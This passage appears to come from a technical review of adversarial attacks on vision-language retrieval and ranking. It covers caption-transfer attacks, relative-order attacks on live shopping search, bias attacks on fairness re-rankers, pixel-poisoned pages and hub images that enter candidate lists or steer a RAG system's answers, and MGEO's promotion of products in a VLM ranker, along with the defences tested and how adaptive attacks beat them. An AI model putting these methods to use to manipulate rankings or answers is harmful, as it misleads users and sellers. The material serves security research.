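Transfer improved greatly in 2026, partly because newer attacks give the image somewhere to go. SGA only pushes an image away from its own captions. SADCA, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, also pulls it towards the captions of 20 unrelated photographs:

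$$\min_{v'} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M}\cos(v', t_m) - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(v', n_k)$$

The t<sub>m</sub> are the photograph's own captions, the n<sub>k</sub> are the unrelated ones, the cosines compare embeddings, and the weight λ is 0.2. SADCA revises the captions and the image in turn over five rounds, using random crops of the image so that the pattern does not depend on one exact view. *Transform to Transfer*, published at CVPR 2026, reports even higher transfer from ALBEF to CLIP.

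The table shows how often each attack kept every correct caption out of the top 1, 5 and 10 results on Flickr30K. All the attacks used ALBEF as the source model and changed one word per caption. The CLIP figures are for the version with a transformer image encoder.

| Attack | Pixel budget | Target | Rank 1 | Rank 5 | Rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 2/255 | ALBEF (white-box) | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.3% |
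| SGA | 2/255 | TCL | 45.4% | 24.9% | 16.5% |
| SGA | 2/255 | CLIP | 33.4% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| SGA, re-run for the SADCA study | 8/255 | CLIP | 36.7% | 19.8% | 12.4% |
| SADCA | 8/255 | CLIP | 81.1% | 62.1% | 55.1% |
| *Transform to Transfer* | 8/255 | CLIP | 92.3% | 85.1% | 78.7% |

The 2026 studies allow four times the pixel change of the earlier ones, but this does not explain the gain on CLIP. The looser limit raised SGA's success from 45.4% to 87.9% on TCL but only from 33.4% to 36.7% on CLIP. Extra computation explains some of the gain. When Li, Xu and colleagues gave SGA as many image steps as SADCA and added a standard image-transformation method, its success on CLIP rose to 49.8%, still well below SADCA's 81.1%. Preparing the full set of SADCA examples took 4.4 hours on one consumer graphics card, versus 0.8 hours for the original SGA.

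Attacks built on CLIP now also work against ALBEF, which matters for two-stage systems because CLIP has no joint stage on which to develop an attack. At 8/255, SADCA's altered pairs kept every correct caption out of ALBEF's top ten for 68.4% of photographs, and those in *Transform to Transfer* did so for 64.0%. Success still depends heavily on the source model, and these figures fell to 20.9% and 26.7% when CLIP used an older type of image encoder.

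### Why rank 1 is not enough

An attack that moves the correct caption from first place to second counts as a full success at rank 1. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that such a change may have little effect on the system as a whole. If the system passes the top five items to an answering model, the model still receives the caption in second place, so only the rank-5 figure measures how often the attack would have kept every correct item from the model.

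The drop in success from rank 1 to rank 10 is largest for the older attacks. When transferred to CLIP, SGA succeeded for one photograph in three at rank 1 but only one in eleven at rank 10. The success rates of the 2026 attacks fall much less, which is better evidence of progress than their rank-1 scores.

Even a rank-10 success shows only that an attack can hide the right match. The experiments did not test whether an attacker could put a chosen item in its place. Some successes may not be errors, because a search system should rank a photograph lower for a caption that no longer describes it. In the examples that *Transform to Transfer* prints, one replacement turns snowmobile riders into bike riders and another turns a pink dress turquoise.

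Li, Xu and colleagues gave newer VLMs photographs and captions altered using ALBEF and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the picture showed what the caption described. The attack success rate was 78.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 86.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 23.9% and 14.4% for unaltered pairs. Pointwise re-rankers answer a similar question, so the result suggests they could be vulnerable too. However, the test involved no ranking, and some of the "no" answers may have been correct because the caption had changed.

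### Reordering products in a live shopping search

An attacker may only need to change the order of the results. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied how to rearrange a few chosen products that already rank near the top. Their Order Attack makes small changes to the photograph that a shopper uses as the query and leaves the product images alone.

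Suppose five products appear in the order A, B, C, D, E, and the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B. With white-box access, the attacker minimises the sum of all violations of that order:

$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; d(q', c_{p_i}) - d(q', c_{p_j})\big)$$

Here q′ is the altered query image, d is the distance between embeddings, and c<sub>p<sub>i</sub></sub> is the product that should come i-th. A pair adds to the loss only if the product that should come later is closer to the query. A second term keeps the chosen products near the top, because even a small change to the query can send them far down the list.

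Some orders are impossible. If the embeddings of three products lie on a straight line, no query can be farthest from the middle one. The attack can then only put as many pairs as possible in the desired order.

A live service hides the distances and shows only the first results. Zhou and colleagues replaced the loss with a score that an attacker can calculate from the visible list:

$$\tau_S = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}}\sum_{i>j} S_{ij}$$

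In this formula, k is the number of chosen products. S<sub>ij</sub> is +1 if products i and j appear in the wanted order, and −1 if they appear in the wrong order or either is missing from the visible results. With five products there are ten pairs, so seven right and three wrong give a score of 0.4. The attacker tries small changes to the query image, calculates the score for each, and uses the differences to choose the next change.

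The missing-product penalty matters because an attack can put the products in the intended order while pushing them too far down the ranking to be seen. In a laboratory test on photographs from online shops, one search method with a budget of 16/255 scored 0.37 when the whole ranking was visible, but the five products had dropped to an average position of about 1,280. The score fell to 0.15 when only the top 50 results were visible, and to 0.03 when only the top five were. Smaller changes to the query often worked better because they kept the products within the visible results.

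Zhou and colleagues then tested SnapShop, JD's live image search, which returned 50 products per query. In one demonstration, they obtained the exact order they wanted for five products after 200 queries. In a larger test with random target orders and 100 queries per attempt, they averaged a score of 0.39 over 204 attempts. At that score, about 70% of pairs are in the wanted order, compared with about 50% by chance. Scores ranged from −0.6 to a perfect 1. The average fell to 0.19 for ten products and was close to zero for 25. Tests on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search gave similar results.

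The attack exploits the comparison between the query's embedding and those of the products, which normally happens in the first stage. The live tests covered each service as a whole, so the visible results can't show whether a retriever or a later re-ranker moved the products. The 2021 results also don't show how either service would respond today.

The attacker also needs shoppers to search with the altered photograph. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a dishonest seller could place such photographs on web pages for shoppers to find, though they did not test this. Newer attacks on prompted VLM rankers instead alter the product listing, which a seller already controls.

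### Misleading a fairness re-ranker

Some re-rankers reorder results for reasons other than relevance. In *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) attacked one that aims to show a fair mix of people. In their search engine, Fair Maximal Marginal Relevance (FMMR), an algorithm from Shopify, reorders the results after the usual retriever and joint re-ranker.

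FMMR fills the list one image at a time, weighing each candidate's relevance against how much its embedding differs from those of the images already chosen. It uses no demographic labels, but the embeddings carry information about how people look, so choosing varied embeddings tends to vary the people shown.

Ghosh and colleagues assumed the attacker did not know which retrieval model or fairness algorithm the search engine used. They trained a network to add faint patterns to photographs so that two public face-analysis models, Deepface and FairFace, would misclassify a person's demographic group. The patterns could change each colour value by at most 10 out of 255. FMMR used general image embeddings rather than either face-analysis model, so the attack had to transfer to those embeddings.

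The experiment used three queries, "Tennis Player", "Person eating pizza" and "Person at table", which returned 131, 75 and 124 images. The attacker altered between 20% and 100% of the images on each list. The lists came from the unaltered images, so the experiment tested the fairness step with the lists held fixed.

To measure representation, Ghosh and colleagues used skew, a group's share of the top k divided by its share of the whole population. A group that makes up 60% of the population and 75% of the top k has a skew of 1.25, where 1 would be fair. They also estimated how much attention each position receives:

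$$\text{attention}(r) = 36 \times 0.64^{\,r-1}$$

The first result gets 36% of the attention, the second 23% and the tenth less than 1%, so average attention per person can differ between groups even when each group has a fair share of the list.

The summary measure takes the percentage change for light-skinned men, relative to the fair ranking before the attack, and subtracts the lowest percentage change for any other group. If attention to light-skinned men rose by 10% and attention to dark-skinned women fell by 20%, the measure would be 30. It reached about 30 for attention when the attacker controlled a fifth of the images, and exceeded 50 for some list lengths when the attacker controlled all of them. The attack changed nDCG by no more than 0.7%, so a check on relevance alone would probably miss it.

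Ghosh and colleagues found that every version of the attack favoured light-skinned men and none helped a minority group, even though some versions pushed the face-analysis models towards opposite mistakes. If the re-ranker treats some light-skinned people as dark-skinned, it can use them to fill places meant for dark-skinned people. If it treats some dark-skinned people as light-skinned, the dark-skinned group appears smaller, so fewer of its members need to be near the top.

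### Biasing the retriever directly

A more recent fairness attack targets the first stage instead. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) present FairLess in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*. The attacker adds a limited number of poisoned images to the collection that fit the query but favour one demographic group, so a search for the chief executive of a big company might return mostly men. Like hub images, which appear in the results for very many queries, the poisoned images are meant to work even when users phrase the query differently.

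A retrieval system can be biased before any attack. Lazzaro and colleagues cite an earlier finding that CLIP returned an average of 6.4 images of men in its top ten results for gender-neutral queries. They therefore distinguish unfairness caused by the model, by an unbalanced collection, and by deliberate poisoning. They also test queries that name a group, such as "a woman driving", for which a fair system should return images of women rather than an even mix of men and women.

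FairLess assumes white-box access to the retrieval system, so it requires much more knowledge than the 2022 attack, but it does not depend on a fairness re-ranker. Lazzaro and colleagues tested it on two CLIP models, the image-text model BLIP-2, and two versions of CLIP trained to reduce gender or racial bias. FairLess introduced or increased bias even in those two versions. Compressing the images as JPEGs weakened the attack but did not remove the disparities.

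## Getting a poisoned image or page into the candidate list

FairLess adds a group of images to a collection to bias search results. Other attacks add a single item and try to make the retriever return it for one search, a group of related searches, or almost any search. Researchers have tested such attacks on document and photograph search in systems without a separate re-ranker, so their success rates measure how often a poisoned item would enter a candidate list, but not where a re-ranker would then place it.

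### Altered pages in document search

Some document search systems embed a picture of each page, so the operator does not have to extract text, tables and charts separately. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked two such VLM retrievers, DSE and ColPali, with white-box access to both. Their main collection held about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages, and they started from the 100 that ranked lowest across the test queries.

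All three methods use repeated gradient steps, much like PGD, to raise the similarity between a page and a set of queries. Direct optimisation changes the page's own pixels. Noise optimisation learns a separate layer of noise and adds it to the page, which then looks blurry or half-loaded. Mask optimisation shrinks the page, puts a white margin around it and changes only the margin, so the original content stays readable. The attacker can limit the visible damage by changing fewer pixels at each step or by using a narrower margin. Preparing one page took about 10 minutes for DSE and 20 minutes for ColPali on one Nvidia H100.

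Knowing the queries in advance made the attack much easier. Zhuang and colleagues picked ten test queries at random, used ChatGPT to generate nine similar ones for each, and altered each page to target one group of ten at a time. Every altered page ranked first for every query in its group, with all three methods and both retrievers. In a follow-up test on one page, small changes, such as a margin covering 3% of the image, were enough to reach the top five every time.

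For unseen queries, each page was prepared on about 30,000 training queries and tested on 3,610 others. With direct optimisation, one altered page reached the top ten for 41.9% of queries on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali, but ranked first for only 11.8% and 10.3%. The other two methods worked almost as well on DSE, but their pages reached ColPali's top ten for less than 10% of queries. Attacks on unseen queries also needed much more visible changes than attacks on known queries.

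A re-ranker often receives more than ten candidates, so the top-100 results matter more than the top-10 results for a two-stage system. The directly optimised page entered the top 100 for 70.0% of queries on DSE and 52.0% on ColPali. Zhuang and colleagues did not test either model with a re-ranker. A good re-ranker might move these pages down, since their readable content had little to do with the queries.

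The altered pages worked less reliably in collections they weren't prepared for. Zhuang and colleagues placed a page prepared on Wikipedia queries into the ten collections of the original ViDoRe benchmark. On DSE, it reached the top five for 69% and 53% of queries in the two most vulnerable collections, but for 7% or less in the other eight. Adding 100 altered pages instead of one raised the highest rate to 89%, but the rate in a collection of French documents with French queries was still 7%.

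An attacker has less freedom with text than with pixels, because words can't be changed in small steps. The usual attack on text retrievers, HotFlip, searches for replacement words or word fragments that bring a passage closer to the target queries. Zhuang and colleagues say their attacks succeed notably more often than equivalent attacks on text retrievers, but they report no text results for comparison, so the size of the difference is unclear.

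### One embedding per page or many

DSE represents a page with one embedding, while ColPali produces many embeddings for different parts of the page and one for each token of the query. ColPali then calculates a score called MaxSim:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j}\; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Here q<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of the i-th query token and d<sub>j</sub> is the j-th embedding of the page. Each query token is paired with the part of the page that matches it best, and the score is the sum of these similarities. For the query "budget smartphone", one part of the page could match "budget" and another "smartphone".

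ColPali matches each query word to part of a page, while DSE represents the whole page with one embedding. This difference may explain why the two retrievers have different weaknesses. If the attacker knows the queries, different parts of a page can be made to match different words, and attacks on ColPali did need smaller changes than attacks on DSE in that setting. For unseen queries, a page aimed at ColPali needs good matches for many words that the attacker did not prepare for, whereas with DSE the attacker only has to move one embedding close to many queries. Zhuang and colleagues attribute ColPali's greater resistance to its more complex retrieval mechanism, but they did not test this explanation separately.

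### One page that changes both retrieval and the answer

Retrieving a page may not be enough for an attacker who wants to change a chatbot's answer. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, altered a single page image so that the retriever would return it and the answering model would then give a reply that the attacker had chosen. The attack minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

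$$L = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_G L_G$$

$$L_R = \sum_{q \in Q^-} S(q,x') - \sum_{q \in Q^+} S(q,x')$$

$$L_G = \sum_{q \in Q^+} \text{CE}\big(G(q,x'), a^+_q\big) + \sum_{q \in Q^-} \text{CE}\big(G(q,x'), a^-_q\big)$$

In these formulas, x′ is the altered page, Q<sup>+</sup> contains the targeted queries and Q<sup>−</sup> contains the others. S measures similarity, and the retrieval loss L<sub>R</sub> is low when the page is similar to the targeted queries and dissimilar to the rest. In the generation loss L<sub>G</sub>, G is the answering model's output when the page is in its prompt, and CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The desired answer is the attacker's reply a<sup>+</sup> for targeted queries and the correct answer a<sup>−</sup> for all others. Keeping the other answers correct makes the attack harder to notice. Shereen and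 colleagues gave the retrieval loss twice the weight of the generation loss.

The experiments covered two goals. A targeted attack aims to spread a false answer to one or a few queries. A universal attack aims to make the system give the same useless reply to every query, so Q<sup>−</sup> is empty. The main tests used a collection of 1,000 pages about AI, a pixel budget of 8/255 and three small answering models. The retrievers were ColPali, a large version of CLIP, and GME, a newer VLM retriever with one embedding per page.

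The table shows how often each retriever returned the poisoned page for the targeted queries. The white-box ranges cover the three answering models, because each required its own altered images. The one-query results come from only five starting images per combination.

| Attack | Position | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query, white-box | first | 100% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| One query, white-box | top five | 100% | 80–100% | 100% |
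| Five related queries, white-box | first | 80–88% | 12–20% | 20–24% |
| Five related queries, white-box | top five | 80–92% | 56–72% | 56–68% |
| All queries, white-box | first | 90–98% | 0% | 0% |
| All queries, white-box | top five | 99–100% | 5–6% | 13–19% |
| One query, image made by Gemini | first | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The universal attack worked on CLIP but rarely on the newer retrievers. GME resisted it despite using only one embedding per page, so the number of embeddings can't be the whole explanation. Shereen and colleagues point to a difference in geometry. In CLIP, queries and page images form two separate clusters, so an attacker can move one image close to all the queries. ColPali and GME mix queries and images together, so no region is close to every query.

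The small pixel budget may also have helped ColPali resist the attack. Zhuang and colleagues set no fixed budget and got one page into ColPali's top five for 12% of queries on the same AI collection, even though they had prepared the page on Wikipedia queries. But they used a slightly older version of ColPali and did not also try to change the answer.

The universal attack also shows how misleading a frozen-list test can be. When Shereen and colleagues gave the poisoned page images directly to the answering model, those built against GME made it produce the attacker's chosen reply almost word for word on nearly every query. But GME never ranked those images first, and the default system passed only the first result to the answering model, so in normal use the model would not have received them.

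When attackers had no access to the target models and built pixel patterns on other retrievers and answering models, their images never entered the top five, even for a single query. Images that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash created for the query contained readable text and ranked first on GME at least as often as the white-box images, but they barely moved the answers towards the attacker's version. Images from OpenAI's GPT-5 changed the answers more but ranked first in only 20% to 40% of attempts. An attacker who knows the query may therefore only need a page that looks relevant to get into the candidate list. In the universal attack, none of these generated images entered the top five.

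One way Shereen and colleagues tried to protect the answer was to retrieve five pages instead of one, so that the poisoned page made up less of the prompt. They measured the similarity between the system's answer and the attacker's on a scale where 1 means a word-for-word match. With CLIP as the retriever, the extra pages reduced the similarity from 1.00 to −0.05 in the targeted attack. An adaptive attack, prepared with five pages in the prompt, raised it to 0.57. The same adaptation failed against ColPali and GME.

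Another defence used a VLM to judge whether the retrieved images and the answer fitted the query. Two of the three judge models rejected nearly all the attacks. But when Shereen and colleagues added the judge's verdict to the attack objective, between 79% and 100% of the attacks passed. They conclude that a judge does not make the system robust. Images prepared against one judge did not get past the others, however, so a judge that the attacker cannot identify or copy might still be useful. Both defences act after retrieval and leave the poisoned page in the collection.

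### Why one image can lie close to thousands of queries

CLIP's weakness to universal attacks is related to hubness, a property of spaces with many dimensions in which a few points lie unusually close to many others. These natural hubs appear in search results for unrelated queries without any attack. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, created hub images deliberately by moving an image towards the centre of a sample of queries:

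$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f(q_i)}{\lVert f(q_i)\rVert}, \qquad \max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, c\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first formula scales each query embedding to length 1 and takes the average, c. The second changes the image x by a pattern δ, within the budget ε, to bring its embedding as close to c as possible. The attacker does not need to know which other images are in the collection.

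The centre is closer to most queries than the queries are to one another. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity to the centre is about the square root of the average similarity between pairs. In ImageBind, which embeds images, text, audio and other data, two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219. The square root of that is 0.47, close to the 0.454 that Zhang and colleagues measured between captions and their centre.

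ImageBind places images and text in separate regions, so a photograph and its own caption have an average similarity of only 0.311. The attack cannot move an image all the way to the centre of the captions, but its hub image reached an average similarity of 0.392 with them, so it was closer to a caption, on average, than the correct photograph was.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the centre from 100 random captions, added one hub image to 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, and searched with 25,000 captions. With a budget of 16/255, the hub ranked first for 85.1% of queries, or more than 21,000, and in the top ten for 99.0%. With a budget of 8/255, it still ranked first for 62.8%. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 queries.

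The hub reduced the share of queries with the correct photograph in first place from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with it in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. The small drop in the top ten is expected because one hub takes only one place. Zhang and colleagues did not use a re-ranker, but one that recognised the hub as irrelevant would still have had the correct photograph among its candidates for almost as many queries as before.

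Hubs were weaker when the query was also a photograph. Images are fairly similar to one another in these models, so the hub had to beat stronger matches. In a test on bird photographs, hubs ranked first for 4% to 6% of queries on the two most accurate models, but entered the top ten for 88% to 91%. The collection held only 200 photographs, so the top ten covered a twentieth of it. Even so, the results show that an image that seldom ranks first can still reach the re-ranker regularly.

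### What an attacker needs to build a hub

How well hubs transferred to another model depended on how closely the models were related. Zhang and colleagues built hubs on three models and tested them on a fourth. Success at rank 1 was about 77% when the three included a model closely related to the fourth, and at most 0.2% when they did not. They also tested an image-search application from the vector database company Pinecone, using a public version of CLIP to build the hubs. Those hubs entered the top five for 31.7% of queries, again in the small bird collection.

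An attacker can also build hubs without real user queries, though these hubs are less effective. Hubs built from the captions of a video dataset ranked first for 35.8% of the MSCOCO queries. Hubs built from bird descriptions ranked first for only 4.8%, because those descriptions covered a much narrower subject.

A spammer might want to appear in every search, but a seller is more likely to want to appear in searches for one kind of product. To target searches this way, Zhang and colleagues averaged only queries that contained a chosen word or belonged to a cluster of queries with similar meanings. Hubs for a word entered the top ten for 61.7% of the intended queries and at most 0.7% of the others. Hubs for a cluster ranked first for all the intended queries but also entered the top ten for 18.4% of the others, which made them easier to notice.

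### Correcting for hubness

Search engineers already have methods to reduce natural hubness. Querybank normalisation (QB-Norm) keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of an image that is close to many of them:

$$s'(q,d) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, s(q,d)\big)}{\sum_{b \in B_d}\exp\big(\beta\, s(b,d)\big)}$$

Here, s is the original similarity, B<sub>d</sub> contains the bank queries most similar to image d, and β controls the strength of the correction. An image with high similarity to many bank queries has a large denominator, so its new score is low. The correction applies only if the top-ranked image also appears among the top results for at least one query in the bank.

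QB-Norm reduced the universal hub's success at rank 1 from 85.1% to zero, and the correct photograph ranked first for 49.7% of queries, slightly more than before the attack. The hub still entered the top ten for 12.2% of queries. A version of QB-Norm over 100 times faster kept the hub out of first place for 96.7% of queries but let it into the top ten for 45.2%, so the re-ranker in a two-stage system would still have received it for those queries.

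The method was much less effective against hubs aimed at a particular subject. Hubs aimed at a word still entered the top ten for 53.6% of their intended queries, compared with 61.7% without the defence. Hubs aimed at a cluster still ranked first for 95.3% of theirs. Zhang and colleagues explain that the bank represents typical queries, while these hubs are close only to a narrow group of atypical ones.

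The correction also takes a lot of computation, since the operator has to recalculate the stored similarities whenever the collection changes. If the operator does this only periodically, the correction doesn't apply to a new hub until the next update. The results above assume an immediate update.

Zhang and colleagues also considered changing images before embedding them, for example by compressing or blurring them, which is a simple form of the image purification that later defences use. These changes reduced normal search accuracy and did not stop an adaptive attacker. When the attacker allowed for the changes while preparing the hubs, the hubs still ranked first for 24.6% of queries.

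### Surviving a change of wording

An attacker interested in one subject may know what people search for but not the words they will use. Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Poison once, fool many*, studied this problem with an attack called Collisio. It starts from one target query, generates up to 15 variants, and alters an image to match all of them:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{q \in Q}\cos\big(f_T(q),\, f_I(\hat{x})\big)$$

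Q contains the target query and its variants, and f<sub>T</sub> and f<sub>I</sub> are the text and image encoders. Lazzaro and colleagues generated variants by replacing words with synonyms, by asking a language model to rephrase the query, or by captioning the images that the target system returned for the original query. The captioning method works only if the attacker can search the system. In their tests, the target query was one human-written caption of a photograph, and the users' searches were other captions of the same photograph.

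How much the attack needed caption variants depended on the retriever. On Flickr30k with a budget of 8/255, an image prepared for a single caption also ranked first for 92.6% of the reworded searches on CLIP. On BLIP-2, a more accurate retriever, success at rank 1 fell from 99.0% for the exact caption to 49.0% for reworded ones. Using captions of a returned image as variants raised the latter to 61.0%, while using synonyms made almost no difference.

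Wording had much less effect on whether the image reached the top five. Even without any variants, the image reached BLIP-2's top five for 88.4% of reworded searches, and Collisio's best variants raised this to 93.8%. On the larger MSCOCO collection, the rate rose from 62.8% to 72.9%.

Lazzaro and colleagues tested two defences on CLIP. The stronger version of FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP on altered images, kept success at rank 1 below 20% with budgets up to 16/255. At that budget, the poisoned image still entered the top five for more than 40% of searches on Flickr30k. JPEG compression also reduced success. Stronger compression worked better against large changes but lowered normal accuracy. They did not test an attacker who prepared for the compression.

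An experiment by Lazzaro and colleagues gives an early indication of what a joint re-ranker might do. They prepared their images using cosine similarity, then ranked the results by BLIP-2's joint matching score, a type of score that ALBEF also uses in its second stage. The table shows the attack's success for reworded searches with a budget of 8/255 and no query variants.

| Collection | Ranking score | First | Top five |
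|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | cosine similarity | 49.0% | 88.4% |
| Flickr30k | joint matching score | 6.9% | 81.7% |
| MSCOCO | cosine similarity | 33.7% | 62.8% |
| MSCOCO | joint matching score | 4.1% | 47.7% |

Joint scoring nearly always kept the poisoned image out of first place, but on Flickr30k it left the image in the top five for about 80% of searches. It would therefore protect a shopping agent that receives only the first result much better than an answering model that receives five. Lazzaro and colleagues used the matching score as another way to rank the collection, not as a second stage, so the experiment does not measure a complete pipeline. They also did not design the images to raise the matching score, and an attacker who did might get an image into first place more often.

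## Promoting one product in a vision-language model's list of ten

Attacks on retrievers try to get an item onto the candidate list. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a seller whose product is already on the list and who wants it ranked first. Their attack, MGEO, changes the product's photograph and description together. The name comes from generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing one's own content so that an AI system shows it more prominently.

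### One listing among ten

Du and colleagues collected Amazon product pages in ten categories, such as baby strollers, desk lamps and lipstick. For listwise re-ranking, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open, general-purpose VLM from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten product images, then the ten names and descriptions, then a request for, say, a high-quality mop. The model replied with a numbered list and a short reason for each position.

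The seller controls one listing and cannot change the other nine. Du and colleagues tested the attack with each product in turn as the seller's target. The attack assumes white-box access to the ranker. They say a real seller would not have the platform's model and would have to prepare the attack on a similar open model, but they did not test whether the attack transfers.

### How MGEO changes the text and the picture

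Both halves of the attack are designed to produce the same reply, a list that begins with the seller's product. The target loss is low when the model gives that reply a high probability.

MGEO alters the text by adding a passage to the end of the product's description. It optimises this passage using an objective adapted from StealthRank, an earlier attack on text-only rankers. One term rewards a higher rank, another keeps the passage fluent and consistent with the original description, and a third penalises obvious promotional words, such as "top" and "recommend", which a platform could easily filter.

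The text attack adjusts a score for every possible word at each position, then picks the highest-scoring word for each. The finished passage only approximates what the attack optimised, which may be one reason the text attack was weaker than the image attack.

For the picture, MGEO uses projected gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{image}} = L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_m L_{\text{mag}}$$

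$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i,j}\big[(\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j})^2\big], \qquad L_{\text{mag}} = \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j}\,|\delta_{i,j,c}|$$

Here δ is the change to the pixel in row i and column j, and c is the colour channel. The smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring changes. Two neighbouring pixels that both brighten by 4 add nothing to the loss, but they add 64 if one brightens by 4 and the other darkens by 4. The loss therefore favours soft patches over speckle. The magnitude loss adds up all the changes, with a larger weight w on the product than on the background.

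MGEO has no perturbation budget and only requires valid pixel values, so it can make a large, visible change if the gain in rank outweighs these penalties.

In each round, the combined attack improves the text while the picture stays fixed, then improves the picture with the new text in place. The next round starts from the altered picture, so the attack can adapt the text and picture to each other.

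### What the average rank changes mean

The table shows the average change in the target product's position, where a negative number means it moved up. The fourth column sums the changes from the two single attacks, and the last shows the result of asking OpenAI's commercial models to improve the listing.

| Category | Text only | Image only | Sum of the two | Both together | Commercial tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
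| Baby stroller | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Basketball | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Chips | −0.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −0.7 |
| Desk lamp | −2.2 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Juice | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| Keyboard | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| Lipstick | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Mop | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Non-stick pan | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.6 | +0.5 |
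| Yoga mat | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| **Average** | **−0.73** | **−1.30** | **−2.03** | **−2.25** | **−0.30** |

Each product in a list of ten took a turn as the target, so the average starting position was 5.5. An attack that always moved the target to first place would change its average position by −4.5. The combined attack achieved half of that, moving the average position from 5.5 to 3.25. A random reordering would produce an average change of zero, not the −4.5 that Du and colleagues describe as the expected change under random promotion. The gain of 2.25 places is therefore unlikely to come from randomness in the model's rankings alone.

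The evidence that the two halves reinforce each other is much weaker. Du and colleagues emphasise that the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, but the average difference is only 0.22 places. The combined attack beat the sum in four categories, equalled it in two and fell short in four. For desk lamps, it did worse than the text attack alone. Baby strollers account for the whole average difference, since the combined attack and the sum both average −2.07 across the other nine categories.

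However, comparing the combined gain with the sum of the separate gains is a strict test. A product in third place can rise by only two positions, so two attacks that each lift it by two can't lift it by four together. Text and image could therefore interact even where the combined gain only equals the sum. Showing this would require error margins, which the paper doesn't give, and more targets than the results appear to cover (about 100, ten per category).

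An average also doesn't show how often the attack would change a buyer's choice. An average gain of 2.25 places could mean that a few products jumped to first place or that many rose slightly. If a shopping agent receives only the first product, a rise from ninth to fourth doesn't affect what it buys.

One printed example shows such a rise for a set of mop pads. Before the attack, the model's output included the objection that the pads were not a complete mop. Afterwards, it included praise for their design. A rival mop that the attacker had not altered also rose five places, from sixth to first. In a listwise prompt, an attack meant to promote one seller's product can therefore help a competitor's just as much.

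### Stronger attacks leave more visible damage

Du and colleagues repeated the combined attack with different penalties on the image changes. The main results use a weight of 5 for both the smoothness and magnitude penalties.

| Penalties on the image changes | Average rank change |
|---|---|
| Both, at double the usual weight | −1.53 |
| Both, at the usual weight | −2.25 |
| Magnitude only | −2.31 |
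| Smoothness only | −2.72 |
| Neither | −2.29 |

Doubling the weights on both the smoothness and magnitude penalties cut the gain by about a third. Removing the smoothness penalty made little difference. Removing the magnitude penalty gave the strongest attack but clearly distorted the pictures, so the magnitude penalty is mainly what hides the attack.

Removing both penalties damaged the image most visibly but did not produce the best ranking. Du and colleagues suggest that the image was fitted too closely to one exact reply, which starts immediately with "1." and the product name. In the test, the model sometimes wrote an introductory sentence first, and the attack failed. This suggests that a small difference in how a platform asks for its rankings could weaken the attack.

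Products also differ in how easily they move up the list. Some rose several places after slight changes to the picture. In one failure case, a product went from last place to first, but the picture had obvious artefacts. The text added to lift a children's basketball from third place to first also looks odd, with missing words and broken grammar. Du and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible and fluent, but they did not ask people to judge the altered listings.

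### From a fixed list to a live shop

MGEO tests its attack on a fixed list of products, so it does not show whether a retriever would still select the product with the altered photograph and longer description. An attack can lose much of its effect before the final stage.

The other nine products also stay fixed, whereas in a real shop they would change from one search to the next. In the January 2026 version, Du and colleagues tested one small model and no defences. They acknowledge that platforms may process listings before ranking them, which could require changes to the attack. A revised version of *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* links to public code, which makes it easier for others to check the attack under these conditions.

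A later benchmark of text-only attacks gives a reason to expect weaker results elsewhere. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, tested 15 ways of promoting an item on 729 targets. The study shares two authors with MGEO and includes StealthRank, the basis of MGEO's text attack. It measures success as a share of the full distance from last place to first:

$$\text{NRG} = \frac{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{after}}}{L-1}$$

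Normalised rank gain (NRG) measures how far the target product moves up a list, relative to the list's length. In a list of ten, one place is worth 0.11. Nimase and colleagues scored the texts StealthRank produced in two ways. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own evaluation script, but fell to 0.05 with a common prompt, the correct format for the model and ten shuffled product orders.

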